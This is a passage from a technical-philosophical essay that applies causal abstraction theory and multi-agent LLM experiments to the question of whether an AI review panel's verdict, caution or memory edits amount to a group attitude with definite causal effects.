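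Woodward's version is safer for AI collectives. An engineer can override ballots to test whether some change in the votes stops a release, but no experiment shows which unrealized situations are closest. Woodward's version also keeps the useful part of the reply, that the verdict is often the better explanation, but it gives up the claim that the group's attitude is a cause and its members' votes are not.

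### What the reply does for fat-handedness

Even with realization-insensitivity, an engineer can change the verdict only by changing the votes or the rule. But if every approving profile leads to a release and no rejecting profile does, any change in the votes that flips the verdict has the same effect on whether a release happens.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, calls this kind of harmlessness conditional irrelevance. *Autonomy generalised* develops the idea into an account of how a higher level can be partly autonomous. Lower-level details matter in general, but some stop mattering once the higher-level facts are fixed. The votes matter to the release because they determine the verdict. Given that the panel has approved, it makes no further difference whether A or D was in the majority.

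An engineer can test whether changing the votes affects the release when the verdict stays the same, but cannot test a change in the verdict with the votes and the rule held fixed. The engineer keeps the verdict at "approve", overrides ballots to produce each of the 16 approving profiles, and checks that the update ships every time. The engineer then does the same for "reject" and the 16 rejecting profiles, checking that the update never ships. If all 32 results match the verdict, changing the votes without changing the verdict does not affect the release. The test does not cover side effects of a new prompt, such as gloomier comments, or the votes' influence on later decisions through the common memory.

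Nobody has a list of the ways the panel's caution could be realized. An engineer could produce caution with several different prompts and check whether the panel treats new updates the same way each time. If it does, that is some evidence that the differences between the prompts don't matter, but only for the kinds of update tested.

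## When setting a group attitude has one definite effect

Suppose an engineer tries three prompts that each make the panel more cautious, and gets three different results. The engineer still doesn't know what the panel's caution does, because the manipulation is ambiguous, like raising total cholesterol without knowing which kind has risen. The theory of causal abstraction defines exactly when this problem arises. It provides a test of whether a coarse causal model of a system correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed one.

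### Two routes to the same result

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) builds on an earlier definition by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues. Its version requires two maps from the detailed level to the coarse one. The state map τ turns each detailed state into a coarse one. For the panel, it turns the five votes into a verdict by majority rule and leaves the release unchanged. The intervention map ω turns each detailed intervention into a coarse one, so setting the votes to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 becomes "set the verdict to approve".

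The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if two routes always end in the same place. An engineer can intervene on the ballots, let the detailed model run and then coarsen the result. Alternatively, the engineer can coarsen the intervention first and let the coarse model run. In symbols, for every permitted intervention i and every background condition u,

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)),

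where M_L is the detailed model, M_H is the coarse one, and τ_U translates the background conditions, such as the quality of the code.

All 16 approving vote profiles pass this test for tonight's release, so setting the verdict to "approve" has one definite effect on the release. But if the release system sends only unanimously approved updates to every customer, two approving profiles can have different results, and no model that contains only the verdict can match both.

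The condition is stricter than Woodward's revised definition of causation, which counts even the fact that the number of approving votes was odd as a cause of the release. Setting the number to "odd" has no definite effect, because an engineer can do it with one approval, which holds the update back, or with three, which ship it. The condition does not help us choose between "the panel approves" and "at least three agents approve", because the state map is the same for both.

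Overriding a single ballot causes an unexpected problem. Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ instead of letting the modeller choose it. Roughly, a detailed intervention counts as setting a coarse variable to a value if the coarse states it leaves possible are exactly those in which the variable has that value. Forcing three ballots to "approve" guarantees an approval, so it counts as setting the verdict. Forcing one ballot to "reject" leaves both verdicts possible, so it counts as doing nothing at the coarse level. But if the panel approved by three to two and the overridden ballot was one of the three approvals, the verdict changes even though the corresponding coarse intervention does nothing. The verdict model is therefore an abstraction only if the engineer excludes overrides that leave the verdict open. That excludes overriding one vote at three to two, which was the clearest way to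 show that a vote is part of the verdict.

One of Beckers and Halpern's examples needs a similar exclusion. A campaign can show two advertisements to 99 voters in three demographic groups. The coarse model keeps only each group's total vote and the winner. It works for interventions on the advertisements, but Beckers and Halpern do not permit interventions on single voters, because it is unclear what making voter 3 vote in favour would mean at the coarse level.

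The condition is easier to meet when the list of permitted interventions is short. Beckers and Halpern show that if the list is empty and only one background condition is possible, two unrelated models can each count as a transformation of the other under Rubenstein and colleagues' definition. Beckers and Halpern's own definition rules this out by covering all background conditions and tying ω to τ. Even so, a claim that the panel's verdict or caution has a definite effect is incomplete without a list of the allowed ways to change that verdict or caution.

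### A linear example

Attitudes such as caution come in degrees, and a natural way to measure a group's attitude is to average its members' attitudes. Suppose each agent on the panel has a caution setting. Let Xᵢ be how many points the engineer raises agent i's setting above its default, and let Yᵢ be the number of extra tests the agent then runs. Each agent responds in proportion, so Yᵢ = bᵢXᵢ, where the effects b₁ to b₅ are 2, 1, 1, 0 and −1. The fifth agent runs fewer tests when it is more cautious because it refers doubtful code to a human instead.

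The engineer wants to raise the panel's mean caution by one point and see what happens to the mean number of tests:

| How the engineer raises the mean of X by 1 | Changes in Y₁ to Y₅ | Change in the mean of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Raise every agent by 1 | 2, 1, 1, 0, −1 | 0.6 |
| Raise only agent 1, by 5 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Raise only agent 4, by 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Raise only agent 5, by 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, −5 | −1 |

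Making the panel one point more cautious on average can therefore increase testing, reduce it or leave it unchanged. The effect can also fall outside the range in the table. If the engineer raises agent 1 by 5 + *c* and lowers agent 5 by *c*, the mean of X still rises by 1, but the mean of Y changes by (2(5 + *c*) + *c*)/5 = 2 + 0.6*c*, which can be any number depending on *c*. If the engineer instead raises agent 1 by one point and lowers agent 5 by one point, mean caution stays the same, but the mean number of tests rises by 0.6, as much as when every agent became more cautious.

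### When an average can be set

Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proves a general condition for such cases. Huang's subject is geographical data that agencies publish as averages for zones, such as counties, but the theorem applies to any group whose members respond linearly and do not affect one another. Let wᵢ be the weight of member i in the average, and let S be the set of directions in which one may change the members, so that s = (s₁, …, sₙ) moves each member i by sᵢ. Setting the mean of X is well defined if and only if there is a single number b such that

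Σ wᵢbᵢsᵢ = b Σ wᵢsᵢ for every s in S.

This b is then the effect of the mean of X on the mean of Y. The proof compares two ways of reaching the same mean of X, which differ by some s for which Σ wᵢsᵢ = 0. They lead to the same mean of Y only if Σ wᵢbᵢsᵢ = 0 as well. This holds for every such s exactly when Σ wᵢbᵢsᵢ is a fixed multiple of Σ wᵢsᵢ.

If the engineer may change the agents in any way, the condition holds only when all the bᵢ are equal. Otherwise the engineer can raise one agent and lower another that responds differently, as with agents 1 and 5 above. If the engineer may only shift every agent by the same amount, the condition always holds, and b is the weighted average of the individual effects, which is 0.6 here.

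Uniform shifts have one definite effect simply because only one uniform shift reaches each mean. This holds even if the agents respond non-linearly. The same is true of any tool that raises the mean by moving the agents in fixed proportions. Suppose a tool moves agents 1, 2 and 3 in the ratio 3 : 1 : 1 and leaves the others alone. Its effect is (3 × 2 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.6 extra tests per point of mean caution. This is as definite as the uniform shift's 0.6, but an engineer who measured one tool's effect would be wrong to expect it from the other.

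Huang also shows that only the overall average effect stays the same however the members are divided into groups. When all members of a group shift by the same amount, the group of agents 1 and 2 has an effect of 1.5 and the group of the remaining three has an effect of 0. If agents 1 and 5 form one group instead, its effect is 0.5 and that of the others is about 0.67. Weighted by group size, the average is again 0.6 for both divisions. The effect of a sub-panel's caution therefore depends partly on where the engineer drew its boundary.

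The assumption that members do not affect one another is a serious limitation for AI collectives, whose agents often read one another's work. An example that Beckers and Halpern take from Rubenstein and colleagues shows how to relax it. Each Xⱼ may affect every member's Y, and the mean of X still has one definite effect under arbitrary changes if every Xⱼ has the same *total* effect on the Ys. Suppose agent 5 refers doubtful code to the other agents, who together run two extra tests for each point of its caution. Its total effect is then −1 + 2 = 1. If agent 4's warnings also prompt a colleague to run one more test, and agent 1's thoroughness saves a colleague one, all five totals equal 1. Raising mean caution by one point then adds one test per agent on average, whichever agents the engineer changes. But agents that respond identically on their own will have unequal total effects if the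 others listen to one of them more than the rest.

The direction of causation between two averages can be ambiguous too. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) describe a system of two pairs of variables in which X₁ affects Y₁ but Y₂ affects X₂. On the panel, caution might make one agent run more tests, while running more tests makes another agent more cautious. An engineer who can adjust only the first agent will find that mean caution affects mean testing and not the reverse, while an engineer who can adjust only the second will find the opposite. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that the direction depends on which actions are available, and they propose defining causation relative to a set of elementary actions. This definition suits an engineer with a fixed list of controls, but two teams with different controls could both be right while disagreeing about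 whether the panel's caution causes its testing.

### Approximate abstraction

Few coarse models satisfy the consistency condition exactly, so *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) measures how far apart the two routes end up. Its basic measure is the largest gap over all permitted interventions and background conditions. Suppose the coarse model predicts 0.6 extra tests per point of mean caution, but the engineer sometimes changes only agent 1 or only agent 5. For a one-point increase in mean caution, the largest gap is 1.6 tests, between the predicted rise of 0.6 and an actual fall of 1.

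The worst case can be too strict a standard. Someone could in principle set a room's temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will almost certainly warm the room evenly. Beckers and colleagues represent such knowledge with an *intervention distribution*, which gives the probability that each detailed intervention was the one that carried out the coarse intervention. They then average the gap over this distribution. For the panel, the probabilities might be:

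| How the engineer raises the mean of X by 1 | Probability | Actual change in the mean of Y | Gap from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise every agent by 1 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Raise only agent 1, by 5 | 0.05 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Raise only agent 5, by 5 | 0.05 | −1 | 1.6 |

The average gap is 0.05 × 1.4 + 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.15, which makes the coarse model look quite accurate even though making the panel more cautious reduces testing one time in 20. Beckers and colleagues also define a measure that is better for detecting rare but serious errors, which is the probability that the gap exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1, this probability is 10%.

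An intervention distribution also gives the coarse intervention a single expected effect, here 0.59 extra tests. But this number depends on the engineer's habits as well as the panel, so it would change if a new engineer preferred to adjust agent 1.

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, likewise require modellers to state how they carry out coarse interventions. They also warn that small errors can combine into large ones. In their example, two air conditioners affect a room's temperature. They simplify the model in two steps, removing the influence of one air conditioner and then the other, and measure each error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. With both air conditioners at their highest setting, the errors are 0.22 and 0.39 for the separate steps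 but 1.52 for the two combined. The original model gives a 39% chance that the temperature is above the lowest point on the scale, and the final model gives a 0.01% chance.

This matters for group attitudes because engineers derive them in several steps, for example from the activity inside each language model to a vote, and from the votes to a verdict. Even if each step is accurate enough, the steps combined may not be. Rischel and Weichwald's own measure avoids this problem because the total error cannot exceed the sum of the errors at each step. In the air-conditioner example, the steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22 on this measure, and the total error is 0.37.

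Engineers can also test an abstraction by sampling. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than 30 measures on ten simulated systems with known coarse explanations, including a gas, a predator–prey population and a microprocessor. They made invalid versions of the explanations and checked which measures could distinguish them from the valid ones. Only measures based on interventions did so reliably, and only if they also disturbed the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. For the panel, this would mean altering the agents' comments to check that the changes don't affect the release.

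One version of the measure that Méloux and colleagues recommend draws a coarse intervention at random, then draws one of the detailed interventions that would carry it out, and compares the results of the two. In most systems, about 30 draws were enough to detect an invalid explanation almost every time. Rare failures take more draws to find. If only unanimous approval has an unusual effect and the engineer draws approving profiles at random, each draw has a 1 in 16 chance of revealing the problem, and a 95% chance of finding it requires 47 draws. With five ballots it is easier to try all 16 profiles, but nobody has a complete list for an attitude like caution.

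Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived state map can pass their tests, so a good score does not show that the coarse variable is sensible. The engineer still needs another reason to call the variable "caution".

### From members' preferences to a collective's goals

Jørgensen and colleagues extend causal abstraction from states to goals. In their models, the rule that determines a variable can itself change, as when an agent adopts a new strategy. They count a variable as an agent if its rule is always the best response to the rest of the system for some utility function, which scores how desirable each outcome is. A group is a collective agent if a valid abstraction replaces its members with one such agent. The intervention map then translates changes in the members' preferences into changes in the collective's utility function, so an engineer can also use it to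 work out how to change what the collective wants.

In Jørgensen and colleagues' pollution simulation, for example, citizen i's utility is aᵢq − bᵢq² − dᵢQ², where q is the pollution of the citizen's country and Q is the world's total. The first term is the benefit of polluting and the others are its costs. The researchers intervened by lowering each aᵢ by λᵢ, as a tax or a campaign might. They gave each country a utility function of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ², and trained a neural network to translate the changes in its citizens' aᵢ into a change in the ratio A/B.

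Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, this translation is exact. The country adopts the level that maximizes the sum of its citizens' utilities. In that sum, the terms aᵢq add up to (Σ aᵢ)q, and the other terms add up in the same way. Lowering any citizen's aᵢ by λᵢ therefore lowers A by λᵢ. This is the case of equal effects in Huang's theorem, so reducing the country's appetite for pollution by a given amount has one definite effect, no matter whose preferences change.

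Under median voting, by contrast, a citizen's preferred level can change a great deal without affecting the result, as long as it stays on the same side of the median. Even a small change in the median citizen's preference, however, affects the result directly.

Jørgensen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 interventions and tested it on 500 new ones. The table gives the mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries, for the collective-agent model and for the baseline that assumed no change:

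| | VCG | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective-agent model | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Change in error | −95.0% | −88.6% | +9.3% |

An exact translation exists for VCG, so the remaining error there comes from the network's training, not from treating the country as an agent. The result for median voting is more informative, but it depends on the interventions that Jørgensen and colleagues chose. They changed the preferences of everyone in a country by random amounts around a common mean, which is fairly close to a uniform shift. The simulation doesn't show how well the model would predict the effect of a campaign aimed at a few citizens near the median.

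The test of agency is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. In the model, each country's pollution is q = α/2 − δQ, where α = A/B and δ = D/B. Jørgensen and colleagues estimated δ separately for each country, and the network then supplied the five values of α. But setting each α to 2(q + δQ) reproduces any five pollution levels exactly. The network also received the changes to all 1,000 citizens, not only those in the country concerned. It could therefore have fitted any voting rule with sufficiently predictable results, whether or not the countries responded to one another as rational agents would. A stricter test would calculate each country's utility from its own citizens alone and then check how that country reacts when the others change. VCG would pass, but the published results do not show whether median voting would.

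The random dictator's poor result is not clear evidence against agency either. Once the lottery selects a citizen, the country behaves exactly like an agent with that citizen's utility function, but nobody can know in advance who will be selected.

### When a group is not a collective agent

If every outcome has the same utility, every action is a best response, so anything counts as an agent under the definition. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its strategy differs between at least two contexts, where a context is a way the rest of the system might work.

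They prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent under a strong abstraction, where every coarse intervention corresponds to some detailed one, if two conditions hold. Each member's strategy must stay the same however the rest of the system works, and the coarse description must preserve every difference in the information the group responds to. Suppose the panel's agents have fixed strategies, and the company secretly starts to release the updates they reject. The agents keep voting as before. They still respond to the code, but neither they nor the panel adapts to the votes' new effects, as something pursuing a goal would.

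The condition about information prevents a misleading result. Suppose the panel approves 90% of updates with trivial warnings and 10% of those with serious ones, but the coarse description records only that there was a warning. If 80% of warnings are trivial, the panel approves 74% of updates with a warning. If the share of trivial warnings then falls to 20%, it approves 26%. The panel seems to have become far more cautious, although no agent has changed its strategy.

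Whether several agents with the same goal form a collective agent can depend on how they reason about one another. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a utility of 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and 0 if they differ. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by changing alone. They become equivalent to a single agent if each assumes that the other will adapt to its choice.

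### What the behavioural test leaves open

Jørgensen and colleagues' criterion is only about a group's behaviour, and they do not claim that it captures everything philosophers mean by agency. Many utility functions can explain the same behaviour, so a successful prediction does not establish which goal the collective has. The engineer also needs to know how the group would act in new situations, where two goals that fit all the evidence so far may lead to different actions.

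The criterion is also more useful for goals than for beliefs. On List's account, an agent needs states that represent its surroundings as well as states that motivate it. A best response to the surroundings may require accurate information, but meeting the criterion does not show which state of the group carries that information, or whether the group believes anything its members do not. A panel that judges an update fit for release and a panel that only acts as if it did would both meet the criterion.

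The criterion also does not make group-level interventions less fat-handed. In the simulation, the only way to change a country's utility function was to change its citizens' preferences. Under VCG, anyone who knows the change in A can predict the new pollution level without knowing which citizens changed, just as anyone who knows the panel's verdict can predict tonight's release. But the same prediction follows from the citizens' preferences and the voting rule, so a correct prediction cannot show that the country's goal contributes anything beyond them.

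## Changing the shared system prompt or the common memory

When the engineer rewrote the panel's system prompt and the panel turned against the update, the new prompt was a common cause of all five votes. Five agents that had never communicated would also have changed their votes together. To find out whether the prompt did more than change several members at once, the engineer needs to know how it affects the same agents when each runs alone.

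### A two-by-two design

The engineer can make this comparison with a four-cell experiment, testing the old and new prompts on both isolated and interacting agents. Isolated agents read the prompt and the update, then vote without seeing what the others wrote. Interacting agents read one another's comments before voting. The language model, the updates and the majority rule are the same in all four cells.

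Suppose the new prompt cuts an isolated agent's approval rate from 70% to 50%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If each agent approves independently with probability *p*, the panel approves with probability

*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)²,

which is 84% when *p* is 0.7 and 50% when *p* is 0.5. The last column gives the results for the interacting panel:

| Prompt | One isolated agent approves | Prediction for five independent votes | Interacting panel approves |
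|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| New | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Change | −20 points | −34 points | −68 points |

Even without interaction, the panel's approval falls further than a single member's, because majority voting exaggerates a lead among the voters. A stronger response from the panel than from its members is therefore not evidence of interaction, let alone of a group attitude. But the interacting panel's approval falls by 68 points, twice the fall expected from independent voting. The two settings differ only in whether the members interact, so interaction caused the extra fall.

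The prediction is easy to get wrong if it relies on the average approval rate. Suppose half the updates are routine and half are complicated, and that under the old prompt isolated agents approve every routine update and approve a complicated one 40% of the time. Their average approval rate is still 70%. If that rate applied to every update, a majority of five isolated agents would approve 84% of them. In this case, though, a majority would approve all the routine updates and only 32% of the complicated ones, or 66% overall. An engineer who started from the average would mistake the 18-point difference for an effect of interaction. It is safer to collect five isolated votes on each update and count the majorities.

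Interacting agents also write and read more text than isolated ones, so the effects of cooperation can be confused with those of extra computation, as Fan and colleagues warn. The isolated agents therefore need as many turns to reconsider as the interacting ones get.

This control can matter a great deal. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, ran a close relative of the two-by-two design with groups of eight copies of one model. Interacting agents discussed a budget for 30 rounds, and isolated agents did not discuss it at all. In some groups, half the agents privately received a brief that favoured one view of the budget and half received a brief that favoured another. All agents answered a personality questionnaire twice, and Zheng and colleagues added up how far the scores on five traits had moved. The questions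 had nothing to do with the budget. The average movement was:

| | Community grants: isolated | Community grants: interacting | Workforce budget: isolated | Workforce budget: interacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No briefs | 1.19 | 2.41 | 0.98 | 1.36 |
| Private briefs | 0.76 | 1.68 | 0.71 | 1.63 |

Among agents with briefs, interaction added about 0.92 points in one scenario and 0.91 in the other. Another group had the same briefs and as many turns as the interacting agents but wrote alone, and their answers moved by 1.45 and 1.43 points. Extra writing therefore produced about three quarters of the apparent effect of interaction, and the remainder could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39).

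Zheng and colleagues also argue that agents that have influenced one another are not independent observations, so each interacting group counts as a single observation. For example, an engineer who runs ten panels of five agents has ten observations rather than fifty.

### From interaction to a group attitude

If the engineer takes all these precautions and still finds an effect of interaction, the cause could be very simple. Suppose the first agent votes as it would alone and the other four copy it. The panel then approves 70% of updates under the old prompt and 50% under the new one, so the prompt's effect is 20 points instead of the predicted 34. Interaction has changed the prompt's effect, but the panel's judgment is just the first agent's judgment.

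A more realistic kind of copying can make two prompts look alike in isolation and differ widely in a group. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents the opinions of all the others in their group and asked them to choose between two opposed views. Across nine LLMs and 100 pairs of views, one formula fitted the probability of choosing the first view well in almost every case:

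P(*m*) = ½(1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]).

Here *m* is the share of agents that hold the first view minus the share that hold the second, *h* is the agent's own leaning, and β is the strength of its tendency to follow the majority. When the group is evenly divided, *m* is 0 and the probability depends only on the product β*h*. An agent in that position, like an isolated one, has no majority to follow. Two prompts could therefore produce the same answer there and very different groups, as these invented values show:

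| | β | *h* | Approval when the others are evenly split | Approval once a large group settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 55% | 60% |
| Prompt B | 2 | 0.05 | 55% | 98% or 3%, depending on how it started |

De Marzo and colleagues found that β and *h* vary between models and topics, and a system prompt may well shift both.

Some instructions have no effect until agents interact, because they concern how agents treat one another. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) compares discussion with a majority vote over the members' independent answers. It models conforming teams with only two quantities, the accuracy of a single agent and the rate at which agents withhold dissent. Instructions systematically shifted the rate of withholding. An isolated agent has nobody to dissent from, so this effect would not appear in the isolated cells of a two-by-two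 design.

Conversely, a prompt can change what the members do without moving the group's opinion in the expected direction. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), a rule that had agents express their values led to more discussion, but not to the polarization that the tested theory predicted.

In all of these cases, the interaction consists of one member's state affecting another's. The votes and the rule still determine the verdict in every cell of the design, so the exclusion argument applies to an interacting panel as much as to five isolated agents. Comparing the four cells can show that the prompt works partly through relations between members, but not that the panel holds an attitude in List's sense. Such an attitude has to guide what the panel does and fit reasonably well with its other attitudes.

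An engineer could test for that by asking linked questions. As described earlier, a majority can accept that the code is correct and that the update is urgent, yet reject the claim that both are true. If isolated agents under the new prompt produced such contradictions, and interacting agents under the same prompt noticed and removed them, the panel would be helping to keep its own attitudes consistent. This would be better evidence than any change in the approval rate, though a single agent might be making all the corrections.

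### Prompts that change coordination

The best-known experiment on prompts and group structure, Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), varies the prompt only among interacting agents. In each group, ten GPT-4.1 agents guessed numbers from 0 to 50 that should add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the group's size and could not see one another's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Identical agents do badly at this because when all ten raise their guesses by one, the total rises by ten. To hit most targets, some agents must change their guesses while others keep theirs.

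Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second prompt also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and told agents to consider, as a secondary approach, what the others might guess and how to complement them. The success rate did not differ significantly between the prompts.

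Coordination did change. Riedl measured how well three agents' current guesses predict the group's next error. After correction for chance, the typical value was about zero under the first two prompts and clearly positive under the third (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Agents with personas also differed from one another more consistently than agents without them, and those told to think about the other agents differed most. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn LLM agents from "mere aggregates" into "higher-order collectives".

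The results support a more modest conclusion. Under the third prompt, three agents revealed no more about the next error than the most informative pair among them, so the coordination consisted of alignment between pairs. Riedl also tested for synergy, which is information that several agents' guesses provide together but none provides alone. In the main analysis, 37% of groups showed significant synergy under the plain prompt, 44% with personas and only 18% with the added instruction. In a stricter version of the test, only groups with the added instruction passed, so any conclusion about synergy depends heavily on the choice of test and is not very secure.

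It is also unclear how much of the prompt's effect came from interaction between the agents. Every agent received feedback that depended on the others' guesses, so the experiment had no condition in which agents worked in isolation. Riedl compares the groups with shuffled data and with simulated agents that follow a fixed strategy, which rules out some explanations that involve no coordination. A more direct control would give each agent feedback recorded from a different group, so that its guesses could not affect what it received. If agents told to think about the others still took on equally distinct roles, the prompt would have changed each of the ten agents separately.

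Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, have since proposed synergy as a general criterion, under which a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. They arrange the evidence for such claims on a ladder from detection through localization, causal identification and control to prediction. Riedl's experiment shows that a prompt can change the measures of coordination, but the evidence linking synergy to success is weaker. Synergy predicted success only in combination with redundancy, the information that agents share. The estimated effect of the third prompt on success through synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

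Even a perfect demonstration of synergy would not establish a group attitude. Suppose two agents vote at random, and a program ships the update if and only if their votes differ. We cannot predict the release from either vote alone, but the two together determine it. All the information about the release is synergistic, yet nobody would say that the pair has judged the update fit to ship. Riedl similarly describes synergy as a structural property that also arises in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated cognition.

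The same kind of instruction can also help one model and hinder another. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) tests five models with and without a prompt module for reasoning about the other agents, in a simulated city where three agents distribute food, medicine and security among the districts. With the module, the more advanced models sometimes coordinated better, while weaker ones often predicted their colleagues wrongly and coordinated worse. Making the agents consider one another is therefore an ambiguous manipulation unless the engineer also specifies the model, unlike a uniform shift, for which a group average has one definite effect.

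### Moral judgments alone and in groups

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* compares isolated agents with interacting ones, a comparison missing from Riedl's experiment. Copies of six models rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to break a moral rule for the greater good. In the solo condition, each agent judged a dilemma independently. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, then each gave a final rating in private. The researchers ran every trial three times.

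Groups gave higher ratings, with an estimated effect of 0.31 on a log-odds scale, which means the odds of a rating above any given point were about 36% higher. The effect was 0.594, or about 81% higher odds, for personal dilemmas, in which the agent must harm someone directly, such as by pushing one person to save five. Ratings did not change significantly for impersonal dilemmas, such as those that involve flipping a switch. All six models shifted on the personal dilemmas, though GPT-4.1 did so significantly only in groups of three.

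The two conditions differed in more than interaction. Agents in groups also had instructions to build on the conversation, reconsider their position if warranted and work towards a shared judgment, and they had several more turns. In terms of the two-by-two design, the study compares an isolated agent under one prompt with an interacting agent under another. A solo agent with six rounds to reconsider its own argument might also have become more utilitarian, and the personality experiment is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

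The ratings are also the wrong kind of evidence for a group attitude. Each agent gave its final rating in private, so the study measures how discussion affects the individual members. The average rating is only an aggregate attitude in List's sense, since nothing depended on it.

The shift towards utilitarian ratings is more favourable to a group-level description, because it appeared in all six models even though the changes behind it varied. On follow-up questionnaires, GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when the gain was high, while Llama 3.3 groups also became more favourable to some actions with the worst overall outcomes. The claim that discussion makes these groups more utilitarian therefore holds across several kinds of change in their members. List and Spiekermann think a holistic explanation is appropriate when a group-level pattern is robust in this way. The robustness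 shown here is small, since it covers only six models and one type of dilemma.

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) improves on the earlier design by pairing each group run with a solo run of the same agents. This separates the diversity of opinion that a group loses through interaction from what its members lose anyway. The groups lost more diversity than the solo agents did. They also ended up more extreme instead of meeting in the middle, and in 53 runs every agent that took a position finished on the same side. An operator who treats these agents as several independent checks therefore has, in effect, only one.

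*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents lose as they reach agreement. The researchers used 710 moral disputes from Reddit on which human judges had disagreed and 1,044 issues from the news. They divided the facts of each case among the agents, assigned each agent an initial position, and let the agents discuss the case for three rounds. By the end, the agents' messages had lost up to 72% of the facts that the researchers had marked as critical. The losses were largest for GPT-4.1. When all agents could read one another's messages, 47% of the critical facts in the moral disputes survived with GPT-4.1, compared with 77% with Gemini 3 and 78% with Qwen 3.5.

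Wan and colleagues counted facts in what the agents wrote, and an agent may still have access to a fact it no longer mentions. But a fact that nobody mentions can't influence the agents who never had it. A group that has pooled its evidence and one that has forgotten most of it could reach the same verdict with the same votes, so the votes alone can't distinguish them.

Developers can also combine a shared text with a change in how members relate to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compares a single AI consultant with teams of 11 and 12 agents and scores their proposals for ethical compliance. The measures included a safety document and an ethics lead with authority over the team and a position outside the normal chain of delegation. A team with the ethics lead scored better than the single agent, and a team with both measures scored best. The document resembles a longer prompt, so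 giving it to a single agent would show its effect on each member. The ethics lead can't be tested this way because the role requires a team.

### When an edit to the memory reaches the members

It is easier to tell which agents a change has affected when the engineer edits the common memory instead of the system prompt. Every agent receives the system prompt at the start of every task, but a memory entry has no effect until an agent reads it. Suppose the panel recorded on Monday that a payment library has a serious defect. That night, the engineer learns that this was a mistake and changes the entry to say the library is sound. On Tuesday, only the second agent looks up the library before voting. Unless it mentions the entry to the others, the edit can change only that agent's vote, and the engineer can see in the log which agent read the entry.

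*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, reports that early systems gave each agent its own memory and let agents exchange messages, which led to duplicated work and fragmented information. To address this, later systems added common memories that all agents could use, such as databases and shared documents. These became cluttered, agents competed to write to the same place, and the systems lacked controls over who could read what.

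Several studies have measured what happens when researchers add, move or divide such a store:

- In *Learning to Share* (2026), several teams worked in parallel. Giving them a shared memory cut the average completion time by 8.4 minutes, and performance was better when the system selected what to store than when it stored everything.
- *LEGOMem* (2025) stored procedures for office tasks. Taking them away from the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the work, and leaving them only with the agents that carry out the tasks noticeably reduced performance, though the team still did better than with no memory.
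- *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) compared separate, shared and mixed memories in teams that write software. Separate memories worked best. The paper's explanation is that agents with a shared memory retrieved experiences that had been useful in a different role, such as a debugger's notes when planning.

Memory doesn't always make a measurable difference. In *DPBench* (2026), five agents that competed for shared resources blocked one another in 90% of runs. The rate was 85% when each agent had a private record of the last three steps, and 90% when the record covered five. With only 20 runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

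The form of a memory may matter as well as its contents. Zheng and colleagues replaced their agents' structured notes with word-for-word excerpts from the conversations. With the excerpts, personality scores moved 1.71 and 0.96 points more in the two scenarios than they did for agents that had neither briefs nor discussion. With structured notes, the extra movement was 0.49 and 0.65 points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that structured notes help to keep agents stable. Each condition had only three runs, too few for their test to reach significance however large the effect.

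The effects of a memory entry therefore depend on which agent reads it, in what role and in what form. "Change the common memory" covers many different manipulations, so an engineer who knows the effect of one edit should not expect the next to have the same effect.

### Narrow and broad bases

Whether a memory edit intervenes on a group attitude depends on which facts fix that attitude (its supervenience base). A narrow base contains only the members' attitudes, so two panels whose agents have exactly the same attitudes must also have the same group attitudes. A broad base also includes the members' relations to one another, as well as parts of their environment such as records, procedures and equipment. Panels with matching members may then have different group attitudes because one has a different entry in its common memory.

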